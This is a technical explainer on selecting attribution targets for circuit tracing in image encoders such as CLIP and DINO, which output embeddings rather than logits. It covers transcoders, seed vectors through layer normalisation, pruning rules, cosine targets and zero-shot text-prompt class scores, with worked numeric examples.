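# Choosing attribution targets for image encoders that output embeddings rather than logits

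## Image encoders, embeddings and circuit tracing

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into an embedding, which is a vector usually made up of several hundred numbers. Other software can compare, search or classify these vectors. Pictures with similar content tend to get similar vectors. Two widely used encoders are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and DINO, which Facebook AI Research published the same year.

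Circuit tracing is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs internally. The researcher picks one number that the network produced, called the attribution target, and works backwards to find the internal features that raised or lowered it. A language model outputs one such number for each word or word fragment that could come next. An image encoder outputs an embedding instead, so a researcher who wants to explain CLIP's embedding of a heron photograph must first choose a number to compute from that embedding and use as the target.

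### From picture to embedding

Most current encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel picture gives 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. A linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a vector (768 numbers in the "base" size of CLIP and DINO), and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors are called tokens. CLIP and DINO put one more token in front, the class token, which starts from a learned value and doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

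The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base models. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small nonlinear network that works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's current vector instead of replacing it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update for one token at layer $l$ as

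$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{\text{head } h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big).$$

Their formula describes language models, where attention brings in information only from the token itself and those before it. In a vision transformer, every token can draw on every other, but the rest of the formula still applies. The residual stream is a running total, so one can split a token's state exactly into what each earlier sublayer added. Circuit tracing depends on this split.

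The last layer outputs about fifty vectors, which the encoder has to pool into one. CLIP and DINO take the class token and drop the rest. Other encoders average the patch tokens. SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP from Google, uses attention pooling, in which a learned query vector gives each patch token a weight and the weighted mixture passes through one more small MLP. The pooling method determines where a trace can begin. Under class-token pooling, the final states of the patch tokens don't affect the embedding. The last patch-token states that affect it are those one layer earlier, which the last attention sublayer reads. In the paper on *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit for interpreting vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report that when they decomposed CLIP's internal states into sparse features, the class token used more of the available features in deeper layers and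 the patch tokens used fewer. This is consistent with information moving from the patch tokens to the class token.

CLIP then multiplies the normalised class token by a projection matrix $P$, which in the base model takes 768 numbers to 512. DINO has no such step once training is over:

$$e_{\text{CLIP}} = P\,\text{LN}(x_{\text{class}}), \qquad e_{\text{DINO}} = \text{LN}(x_{\text{class}}),$$

where LN is the final layer normalisation, which centres and rescales the vector.

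A supervised classifier has one more matrix at this point, with a row for each class. The dot product of a row with the pooled vector is that class's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. A researcher can trace the logit for "heron" because the training labels determine which row represents that class. A language model's unembedding matrix is a larger version of the same thing, with a row for every entry in the vocabulary.

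The coordinates of an embedding have no names, and CLIP's training objective doesn't determine what each one represents. The objective uses image and text embeddings only through their dot products, after scaling each to unit length, so rotating both sets together could change what coordinate 17 represents without changing any score. Joseph and colleagues count this among the differences between vision and language interpretability, since vision transformers lack "a canonical dictionary" and their outputs usually need special decoding, such as cosine similarity.

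### CLIP and DINO training

How an encoder learned decides which targets exist for it. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the web, using an image encoder and a text encoder side by side. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the training code computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption and divides it by a learned temperature, which gives a table of scores $s_{ij}$. The loss for picture $i$ is

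$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij})}.$$

A picture's contrastive loss is small when the picture lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A matching term does the same for each caption across the pictures. This training also gives any sentence an embedding in the same space as the pictures, so text can supply a direction to trace. But the picture's loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to its similarity with every caption leaves the loss unchanged. This half of the training therefore determines how much better one caption should fit than another, but not how high any single similarity should be.

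DINO learned without captions or labels, through self-distillation. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops and distortions of the same picture, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. During training, an extra head turns each embedding into a long list of scores, but users normally discard the head, and the scores have no names, just like the embedding's entries. DINO also has no text encoder, so a researcher who wants to trace "heron" has to bring the concept from outside, for instance through labelled pictures.

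### Transcoders and the replacement model

The MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing. An early feature can affect a late one through all the MLPs in between, each with thousands of neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a wider substitute for one MLP, with far more internal units, most of them at zero on any given input. Dunefsky and colleagues define it, for an MLP input $x$, by

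$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and train it to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes errors in reproducing the MLP's output, and the second keeps the activations $a$ sparse. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A sparse autoencoder, the more common tool, has the same architecture but reconstructs its own input, so it decomposes the network's activations at one point without explaining the MLP's computation.

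With transcoders in place, feature $i$ contributes to a later feature $j$ at the same token, along the residual stream, the amount

$$a_i \,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,j}\big).$$

The activation $a_i$ depends on the input, but the dot product is fixed once training ends. If $a_i$ is 2 and the dot product is 0.3, feature $i$ adds 0.6 to the input of feature $j$. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same factorisation to image models, using transcoders that keep the 1,024 strongest features and set the others to zero.

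One drawback is that similar features tend to turn up in layer after layer and fill a graph with near-duplicates. Cross-layer transcoders address this by letting a feature write to its own layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the paper from Anthropic that set out the method now in common use, give the equations

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

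Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and passes the others unchanged. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The drawback is that, for a network of $L$ layers, a cross-layer transcoder has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) took 17 hours on eight H100 processors to train a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer on a 16-layer language model.

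Fewer open transcoders are available for image encoders. Joseph and colleagues trained transcoders on ImageNet for every layer of CLIP's base model and released them, but for DINO they released only sparse autoencoders. A researcher who wants to trace DINO through transcoders would have to find them elsewhere or train them, which the toolkit supports. Vision features may also be less sparse. The same team counted 500 or more active autoencoder features per patch in CLIP, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the small language model GPT-2. If transcoders behave similarly, graphs for images will start out with many nodes.

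The replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP output, and it copies the original imperfectly. In an 18-layer language model, the replacement model built with Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder gave the same most likely next token as the original in about half of the test cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study one input, they therefore built a *local* replacement model, which reuses the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original's run on that input and adds back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct as an error term. Its activations and outputs then match the original exactly on that input. They also altered features in the original network and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph, because an exact match does not show that the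 two models reach the result by the same mechanism.

### Attribution graphs in language models

The local replacement model is linear apart from the activation functions of the features, and from it one can read off an attribution graph for a single input. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to a later node $t$ has the weight

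$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, v_t .$$

The matrix $J$ combines every linear path between the two places, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The vector $v_t$ belongs to the receiving node. If that node is a feature, $v_t$ is its encoder vector. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, apart from any constant bias.

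For an output node, $v_t$ has to come from the vocabulary. One might expect it to be the row of the unembedding matrix for the chosen token, which would make the raw logit the target. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, who apply the algorithm of *Circuit Tracing* to the Qwen-3 language models, specify something slightly different:

$$v_t = u_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V} u_k ,$$

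where $u_t$ is the token's unembedding vector and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. They inject this vector at the final residual stream. The number traced is thus the amount by which the token's logit exceeds the average logit. The subtraction makes sense because probabilities depend only on differences between logits, and a feature that raises all of them equally has no effect on what the model outputs. It also means that the standard target in language models is already a contrast, and that computing it takes a complete list of alternatives.

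Which tokens get a node depends on the probabilities the model assigns them. Hanna and Ameisen trace from the smallest set of tokens that covers 95% of the probability, or from the ten most likely tokens if that set has more than ten. Pruning then keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on those logits, and the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. In the work of Ameisen and colleagues, this typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

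Their running example is a prompt that introduces a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and ends after the N of its acronym. The model continues with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter, then through features that promote "DAG" as a whole. "National" has hardly any influence, and the team suspects that it acts mainly by shaping the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. Holding them fixed could matter a good deal in an image encoder with a class token, since attention is the only route from the patches to the embedding. A graph can show what the class token received from a patch, but not why attention favoured that patch.

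Even when a model outputs logits over a vocabulary, the choice of target affects which features stand out. Hanna and Ameisen examined prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Features for the planned noun accounted for only a modest share of the influence on the output. They write that much of the rest likely flows through features that promote articles in general, both "a" and "an". Tracing the difference between the two logits should cancel most of this shared influence.

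### A single number from an unnamed vector

Work on images has often had a ready-made attribution target. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as input but outputs text, so the graphs' output nodes are still logits. *DifFRACT* (2026) studies an image-generation model, which has no output vocabulary. Each of its graphs explains one transcoder feature at one layer, position and generation step, not the whole image.

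A standalone encoder leaves the choice of attribution target open. The backward pass needs one number, but CLIP's base model outputs 512. The simplest way to get one is to take the dot product $w \cdot e$ of the embedding $e$ with a target vector $w$. Carried back into the last layer as a seed vector, $w$ plays the same role as the unembedding vector in a language model. Mathematically, $w$ can be any direction in the embedding space. The choice of $w$ doesn't affect the edges between features, but it changes the edges into the output node and the influence scores that determine which features survive pruning. Tracing all 512 coordinates separately would not avoid the choice, since someone would still have to weight and combine 512 unlabeled results.

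Researchers can choose from four kinds of attribution target. With CLIP, they can embed a text prompt that names a class and trace the similarity between the picture's embedding and the prompt's. With any encoder, they can use labelled pictures to train a linear head, or average the embeddings of a class into a prototype, and trace the resulting score. If they have neither labels nor text, they can take a direction from the embeddings of other pictures or from the encoder's own features. If another model takes the encoder's output as input, as in a chatbot that accepts pictures, they can trace back from what that model computes with it.

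## How a target becomes the starting point of a trace

A target vector $w$ is a direction in the embedding space, but a transcoder feature adds its decoder vector to the residual stream, one or two operations earlier. Before tracing, the researcher has to carry $w$ back through those operations, which are the projection and the final layer normalisation in CLIP and only the normalisation in DINO. The resulting seed vector $q$ has the same dimension as the residual stream, so its dot product with a feature's decoder vector gives the feature's direct effect on the target per unit of activation.

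### Deriving the seed vector

Let $x$ be the class token's state after the last layer, with $d$ entries. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In matrix form,

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,M x + \beta, \qquad M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

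where $M$ subtracts the mean, $\gamma$ holds the gains and $\beta$ the biases. The only nonlinear part is $\sigma$, because it depends on $x$. The local replacement model removes this dependence by reusing the value of $\sigma$ from the original network's run on the same picture. With $\sigma$ frozen, the target becomes

$$s = w \cdot e = w^{\top} P\,\text{LN}(x) = q \cdot x + w^{\top} P \beta, \qquad q = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, M\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,P^{\top} w.$$

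In CLIP's base model, $P^{\top}$ turns the 512 numbers of $w$ into 768. The gains then reweight these numbers, $M$ removes their mean, and $1/\sigma$ sets the scale. For DINO, the calculation is the same but without $P$.

Since $x$ is a sum of everything that earlier sublayers added to the class token, $q \cdot x$ splits into the same parts. A feature $i$ in the last layer, with activation $a_i$ at the class token, adds $a_i f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i}$ to $x$ and therefore contributes

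$$a_i\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot q\big).$$

This has the same form as an edge between two features, with $q$ in place of the receiving feature's encoder vector.

Hanna and Ameisen mention that one can trace from any direction in activation space, such as one found by training a probe or by subtracting the average activations of two groups of inputs, but they add that few researchers have done so. Injecting a vector at the final residual stream is equivalent to taking its dot product with that stream and running a backward pass. To get $q$ without multiplying the matrices by hand, one can compute $w \cdot e$ as usual, tell the software to treat $\sigma$ as a constant, and take the gradient at $x$.

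Some papers approximate the normalisation step more roughly. Dunefsky and colleagues multiply each vector by a single scaling constant, estimated from the norms of the activations before and after normalisation. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* also treats layer normalisation as linear scaling. A single constant leaves out the centring and the differences between gains, so it could change the order of the features if a few gains are much larger than the rest. There is little reason to use this approximation at the final normalisation, because $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are both known there.

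The formula also shows that some features can't directly affect any target. CLIP's projection takes 768 dimensions to 512, so at least 256 dimensions of the class token's final state never reach the embedding. If a last-layer feature's decoder vector lies entirely within those dimensions, its contribution is zero for every choice of $w$. DINO has no projection, so if no gain is zero, it loses only the direction in which all entries are equal. Adding the same number to every entry leaves $\sigma$ unchanged, so a feature in that direction has no effect in the real network either. A feature in CLIP's other discarded directions could still alter the embedding by changing $\sigma$, but a trace with frozen $\sigma$ omits this effect.

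### Constants and error terms

The feature contributions don't add up to the whole score. The term $w^{\top} P \beta$ is the same for every picture and depends on no feature. The decoder biases of the transcoders and the biases of the attention layers add further constants, which vary somewhat between pictures because they pass through $\sigma$ and the attention patterns. The constants don't affect the ranking of features within one picture, but a statement such as "these ten features account for 60% of the score" is only meaningful if the researcher says whether the score includes them.

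The transcoders' reconstruction errors contribute too. An error vector $\epsilon$ at the class token in the last layer contributes $\epsilon \cdot q$, which depends on both the size of the error and its angle to the seed vector. The same transcoder can therefore be accurate for one target and poor for another. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* replaced all twelve MLPs with transcoders and ran the networks without corrections. The new embedding had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.923 for CLIP and 0.968 for DINOv2, the successor to DINO. These averages don't measure how much of the remaining difference lies along a particular $w$, but the error nodes in a graph traced from that $w$ do.

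The contributions of the features, errors, input tokens and constants must sum to $s$ on the image being studied, which makes an implementation easy to test. If the sum is wrong, the software has probably left a nonlinearity in the gradient or dropped a path.

### A small example

Suppose an encoder has an embedding of only two numbers, and that three last-layer features, A, B and C, are active at the class token. After the frozen normalisation and the projection, they add these vectors to the embedding:

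$$A = (2, 0), \qquad B = (0, 1), \qquad C = (1, 1).$$

With no biases or errors, the embedding is $e = (3, 2)$.

If the target is the first coordinate, then $w = (1, 0)$ and the contributions of A, B and C are 2, 0 and 1, which add up to the coordinate's value, 3. If the target is instead a contrast target, the first coordinate minus the second, then $w = (1, -1)$ and the contributions are 2, −1 and 0, which add up to 1. C now contributes nothing because it raises both coordinates by the same amount, although its activation and decoder vector have not changed.

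### The readout site

The derivation started from the class token because CLIP and DINO discard the final patch tokens. No attention sublayer follows the last MLP, so the MLP's outputs at patch tokens can't reach the class token and have zero effect on a class-token target, whatever $w$ is.

An experiment on CLIP fits this. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced the last MLP's output with a cross-layer transcoder's reconstruction, either at the class token only or at every token. They then measured the model's accuracy when it classified images by comparing their embeddings with text prompts. Accuracy was the same in both cases, at 61.31% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 80.54% on ImageNet-100. The divergence from the original class probabilities was also identical to the four decimals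 reported.

In a further test, the team removed the highest-ranked layer's contribution for each picture. This time the two conditions differed slightly on CIFAR-100, with 59.91% for the class token and 59.68% for all tokens. The difference may come from the ranking rather than the patch outputs themselves. The ranking averages over whichever tokens are included, so the team probably removed different layers in the two conditions for some pictures.

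Patch tokens come in one step earlier, through the last attention sublayer. Dunefsky and colleagues carry a feature's vector back through an attention head by multiplying it by the transpose of the head's value-and-output matrix $W_{OV}$ and by the attention weight. Applied to $q$, this gives each patch $p$ a seed vector of its own,

$$q_p = N_p^{\top} \sum_{\text{head } h} \alpha_p^{h}\,\big(W_{OV}^{h}\big)^{\top} q ,$$

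where $\alpha_p^h$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $p$ when it updates the class token, and $N_p$ is the frozen linear part of the normalisation in front of the attention sublayer. A feature at patch $p$ in the second-to-last layer contributes $a_i (f_{\text{dec}}^{\,i} \cdot q_p)$. If every head gives the patch a weight near zero, so that the sum is tiny, its features get almost no credit, however strongly they fire. At the class token, the corresponding vector is $q$ itself plus a term of the same form for the attention that the class token pays to its own earlier state.

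Repeating this step takes the trace back to the pixels. Dunefsky and colleagues note that the recursion along a path gives the same numbers as "input-times-gradient", an older attribution method that multiplies each activation by its gradient. The difference is that the recursion is applied to a network where transcoders have removed the MLPs' nonlinearities from the gradient.

With a cross-layer transcoder, the readout site removes only part of a feature's effect. For example, a feature active at a patch token in layer 5 of a 12-layer encoder has a separate decoder vector for each layer from 5 to 12. Its contribution to the MLP output in layer 12 can't reach the class token, but its contributions in layers 5 to 11 can, through the attention sublayers that follow. The edge formula needs no special case for this, because the matrix $J$ from the patch to the class token is zero for the layer-12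 term.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* merges tokens by averaging activations across patches, so each feature has one node per image and the circuits are much smaller. For a class-token target, multiplying this average by $f_{\text{dec}} \cdot q$ in the last layer would include activity at patches that had no effect on the embedding. The last layer should therefore use only the class token's activations.

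Other pooling methods need different seeds. If an encoder normalises each of its $N$ patch tokens and averages them, every patch gets a seed vector with a factor of $1/N$ and its own $\sigma$, and the last layer's patch features count in full. In SigLIP's attention pooling, the frozen pooling weights and the value and output matrices replace $1/N$. But the pooling step also contains an MLP, and a backward pass that stops at every MLP would lose whatever passes through this one. This MLP therefore also needs a transcoder, or an error node that marks the missing part. Language models that accept images often use the patch tokens directly, which changes the readout site.

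The readout site also affects how far one can trust the transcoders. Chatzoudis and colleagues used them to replace the MLP outputs in all layers of CLIP's base model, letting the errors build up. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 61.74% when they replaced outputs only at the class token, compared with 61.65% for the original model, but fell to 51.12% when they did so at every token. A trace that ends at the class token's own features stays where Chatzoudis and colleagues found the replacement reliable, but it doesn't show where the information in those features came from. Tracing them back to the image requires patch features, whose errors reduced accuracy more. The error nodes in a local replacement model keep the sums exact, but they have no incoming edges, so the trace stops wherever they carry the signal.

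### Edges between features do not depend on the target

The formula for an edge between two features contains neither $w$ nor $q$. Activations, attention patterns and normalisation denominators come from the forward pass, which is complete before anyone chooses a target. *DifFRACT* makes the same point about tracing in an image-generation model, where the gradient from a chosen feature depends only on stored values and learned weights, including that feature's encoder vector. This gradient stays constant as long as the same set of features is active.

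For a given picture and set of transcoders, changing the target changes only the edges into the output node. Suppose the example also has a feature D in an earlier layer, with an edge of 0.8 into C and no edge to any other feature. D's decoder vector lies in directions that the projection discards, so D has no direct effect on the embedding either. The edge from D to C is 0.8 whether the target is the first coordinate or the contrast. But C contributes 1 to the first target and 0 to the second, so D contributes only to the first.

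Comparing targets therefore takes little extra computation. Ameisen and colleagues compute a graph with one backward pass for each receiving node, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. After that, another target on the same picture takes one more backward pass and a new round of pruning. But if two targets give different circuits for the same picture, this is not evidence that the encoder ran two different computations, because the forward pass was the same and both circuits are selected from one larger graph.

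To save memory, researchers often compute only part of the graph. Hanna and Ameisen restrict it to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues sometimes use a queue that puts the features with the most influence on the output first. In both cases, the target determines which edges are computed. A graph saved for one target may therefore lack edges needed to trace another, so a researcher who plans to compare several targets should consider all of them when choosing nodes.

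### Pruning

Since the target enters only through the output edges, it shapes the circuit through the pruning rule, which turns those edges into a decision about every node further back. One such rule is MassFlow, from *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*. It gives the output node a credit of 1 and passes the credit backwards. Each node divides what it has received among the nodes with positive edges into it, in proportion to those edges:

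$$\text{MF}(u) = \sum_{v:\,A_{u \to v} > 0} \frac{A_{u \to v}}{\sum_{u':\,A_{u' \to v} > 0} A_{u' \to v}}\;\text{MF}(v), \qquad \text{MF}(\text{output}) = 1.$$

The rule ignores negative edges, and a branch ends at any node without a positive incoming edge.

For $w = (1, 0)$ in the example, the positive output edges are 2 from A and 1 from C, so A gets 2/3 of the credit and C gets 1/3. If D is the only feature with a positive edge into C, D gets all of C's 1/3. The scores of all the features then add up to 4/3, because C's 1/3 is counted again at D. The rule is meant to work this way, but it means that MassFlow totals across layers are not shares of the target. For the contrast $w = (1, -1)$, only A has a positive output edge, so A gets all the credit and B, C and D get none.

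MassFlow leaves C out of the contrast circuit because C contributes 0, but it leaves B out because B's contribution is negative (−1, compared with 2 for A). Without B, the graph can't explain why the first coordinate exceeds the second by only 1. Reversing the contrast to $(-1, 1)$ changes the contributions of A, B and C to −2, 1 and 0. B then becomes the whole circuit, so the same pair of coordinates has two circuits with no features in common.

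Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of every edge. They scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, which gives a matrix $\bar{A}$, and then add up the influence along paths of every length:

$$\bar{A} + \bar{A}^2 + \bar{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \bar{A})^{-1} - I.$$

In the example, this gives A and B direct shares of 2/3 and 1/3 for either direction of the contrast. The scores no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the target, so one has to look up the signs of the edges. Their method also weights the output nodes by the probabilities of the corresponding tokens, which an embedding doesn't provide. With a single target the weight is 1, but tracing several targets in one graph requires choosing the weights.

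Some evidence suggests that influence along paths is worth computing. Ameisen and colleagues switched off a language model's features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much its output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation alone. For effects of one feature on another, the rank correlation between influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. A similar test for an encoder would need to measure change in something other than output probabilities, and the natural choice is the target itself.

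Some rules also depend on the target's scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops edges whose absolute value is below a fixed threshold. Doubling $w$ doubles every edge into the output node, so more of them pass. Dunefsky and colleagues instead keep a fixed number of top contributors at each step, so doubling $w$ doesn't change which ones are kept. When using a fixed threshold, one should set the length of $w$ before comparing targets.

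### Cosine targets

Users of CLIP seldom work with the raw dot product. They compare embeddings by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(e, w) = \frac{w \cdot e}{\|w\|\,\|e\|},$$

and the length $\|e\|$ in the denominator depends on the features too. The researcher has to decide whether the backward pass should take this into account.

Holding $\|e\|$ fixed at its value for the picture turns the cosine into a linear target, with target vector $w / (\|w\|\,\|e\|)$. In the example, $\|e\| = \sqrt{13} \approx 3.606$. For $w = (1, 0)$, the contributions of A, B and C are 0.555, 0 and 0.277, which add up to the cosine, 0.832. Each is the dot-product contribution divided by 3.606, so a pruning rule based on proportions gives the same circuit for both targets.

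If the length stays in the differentiated graph, the gradient of the cosine with respect to the embedding is

$$\nabla_e \cos(e, w) = \frac{1}{\|e\|}\left(\frac{w}{\|w\|} - \cos(e, w)\,\frac{e}{\|e\|}\right).$$

The second term removes the part of $w$ along $e$. The remainder is perpendicular to the embedding, so it gives credit only for turning the embedding towards $w$, not for making it longer. In the example, the gradient is about $(0.085, -0.128)$, and A, B and C contribute 0.171, −0.128 and −0.043.

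These numbers add up to zero, as they always do when every part of the embedding is included. Changing the length of $e$ leaves its cosine with $w$ unchanged, so the gradient's dot product with $e$ is zero, and the contributions add up to that dot product. They therefore can't be read as shares of the score. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem inside networks, where scale-invariant normalisation layers drive the credit passed back through them towards zero. This is also a reason to freeze $\sigma$ in the final layer normalisation. If $\sigma$ stayed in the graph, $q \cdot x$ would be zero, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero.

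C's contribution changes sign between the two versions, from 0.277 to −0.043, and both numbers are correct. C adds 1 to the first coordinate, a third of that coordinate's value. But C is 45 degrees from $w$ and the whole embedding is only about 34 degrees from it, so strengthening C turns the embedding away from $w$.

One can check this by removing features and computing the cosine again:

| Feature removed | Remaining embedding | New cosine | Actual change | Change predicted with length fixed | Change predicted by the full gradient |
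|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 0.447 | −0.385 | −0.555 | −0.171 |
| B | (3, 1) | 0.949 | +0.117 | 0 | +0.128 |
| C | (2, 1) | 0.894 | +0.062 | −0.277 | +0.043 |

The full gradient gets all three signs right, but its estimate of the size of A's effect is far off, because removing A is a large change and a gradient describes small ones. The fixed-length version gets C's sign wrong. A researcher who traces a fixed-length cosine, removes a feature with a positive contribution and sees the cosine rise might conclude that the transcoder is at fault, when the graph and the experiment measured different quantities. To test a fixed-length graph, one should measure the change in $w \cdot e$, or that change divided by the original length.

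The two versions also behave differently under pruning. With the full gradient, A is the only feature with a positive contribution for $w = (1, 0)$, so MassFlow gives A all the credit and removes C and D, which it keeps when the length is fixed. Direct shares by absolute value are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% for A, B and C with the full gradient, compared with 67%, 0% and 33% with the length fixed. B adds nothing to the first coordinate, but the full gradient still puts it in the circuit because B turns the embedding away from that coordinate.

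Which version to use depends on the comparison. If the question is why a picture matches one description better than another, both scores have the same $\|e\|$ in the denominator, so the length can't affect which is higher and can be held fixed without losing anything relevant. Holding it fixed also makes the contributions add up, which makes the graph easier to read. If the question is why one picture ranks above another for the same description, as in image search, the lengths differ and are part of the answer, so the full gradient is the better starting point. One should then check its largest contributions by removing the corresponding features.

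## Class scores built from text prompts

CLIP's text encoder can turn any class name into a target vector, so a researcher can trace a "heron" score without collecting labelled pictures or training anything. Using DINO this way would first require a trained map from its embeddings into CLIP's text space.

### From class name to target vector

The recipe comes from zero-shot classification, in which CLIP sorts pictures into classes that nobody trained it to separate. One writes the class name into a template, runs the sentence through the text encoder and scales the output to unit length. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the template "An image of a {class}". If $t_c$ is the resulting vector for class $c$, the zero-shot class score is

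$$s_c = t_c \cdot \hat e, \qquad \hat e = \frac{e}{\|e\|},$$

and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The text encoder runs before tracing begins, and the trace treats $t_c$ as a constant. A graph can therefore show which image features moved the picture's embedding towards the sentence, but not which words put the sentence where it is.

Many users write several templates for each class ("a photo of a heron", "a drawing of a heron") and average them. OpenAI's published ImageNet classifier for CLIP uses 80. One scales each sentence's vector to unit length, takes the mean, and scales the mean to unit length again:

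$$t_c = \frac{\sum_j t_{c,j}}{\big\|\sum_j t_{c,j}\big\|}.$$

Because the dot product is linear, a feature's contribution to the averaged target is the average of its contributions under the separate templates, multiplied by a constant that depends only on the class. If a feature moves the embedding towards "a drawing of a heron" and away from "a photo of a heron", its contributions may nearly cancel in the average. Using a separate target for each template makes it possible to check whether drawing style matters.

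The second rescaling matters when subtracting one class score from another, because without it a class whose template vectors are further apart would have a shorter mean vector and so count for less. Two templates whose vectors are 60 degrees apart have a mean of length 0.87, while two that nearly coincide have a mean of length close to 1.

### Similarity, contrast and log-probability

The same prompts give three different numbers to trace. These are the similarity to one prompt, a contrast target, and the log-probability that a softmax over the class list assigns to the class:

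$$s_c, \qquad s_c - \sum_{k \neq c} b_k s_k, \qquad \log p_c = \frac{s_c}{\tau} - \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{s_k}{\tau}\right).$$

The weights $b_k$ sum to 1 and can be placed entirely on one rival class or spread evenly over the list. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the softmax separates the scores. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives its learned value in CLIP as 1/100.

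With the length of $e$ held fixed, the similarity and the contrast are linear, and their target vectors are $t_c$ and $t_c - \sum b_k t_k$, each divided by $\|e\|$. The log-probability is not linear, so the trace has to start from its gradient:

$$\nabla_{\hat e} \log p_c = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(t_c - \sum_k p_k t_k\Big) = \frac{1-p_c}{\tau}\Big(t_c - \sum_{k\neq c} q_k t_k\Big), \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}.$$

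This is a contrast as well, but its rival weights $q_k$ come from the softmax and change from picture to picture.

Suppose a picture scores 0.30 for "heron", 0.28 for "egret" and 0.20 for "teapot". At CLIP's temperature, the probabilities are 0.881, 0.119 and 0.00004, and the egret gets more than 99.9% of the weight on the classes other than heron. Tracing heron's log-probability then amounts to tracing the heron score minus the egret score. At a temperature of 1, the egret and the teapot would get 52% and 48% of that weight. A researcher who forgets to divide the scores by $\tau$ before the softmax therefore traces something close to the heron score minus the average score of all the other classes.

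The class list matters just as much. Deleting "egret" from it raises the heron's probability to 0.99995, switches the contrast to heron minus teapot, and lowers the factor $(1-p_c)/\tau$ from 11.9 to 0.005. The smaller factor has no effect under a rule that divides credit in proportion, such as MassFlow, but a fixed threshold would remove almost every edge into the output. Tracing the log-odds, $\log p_c - \log(1-p_c)$, avoids this problem because their gradient has the same direction but lacks the factor $1-p_c$.

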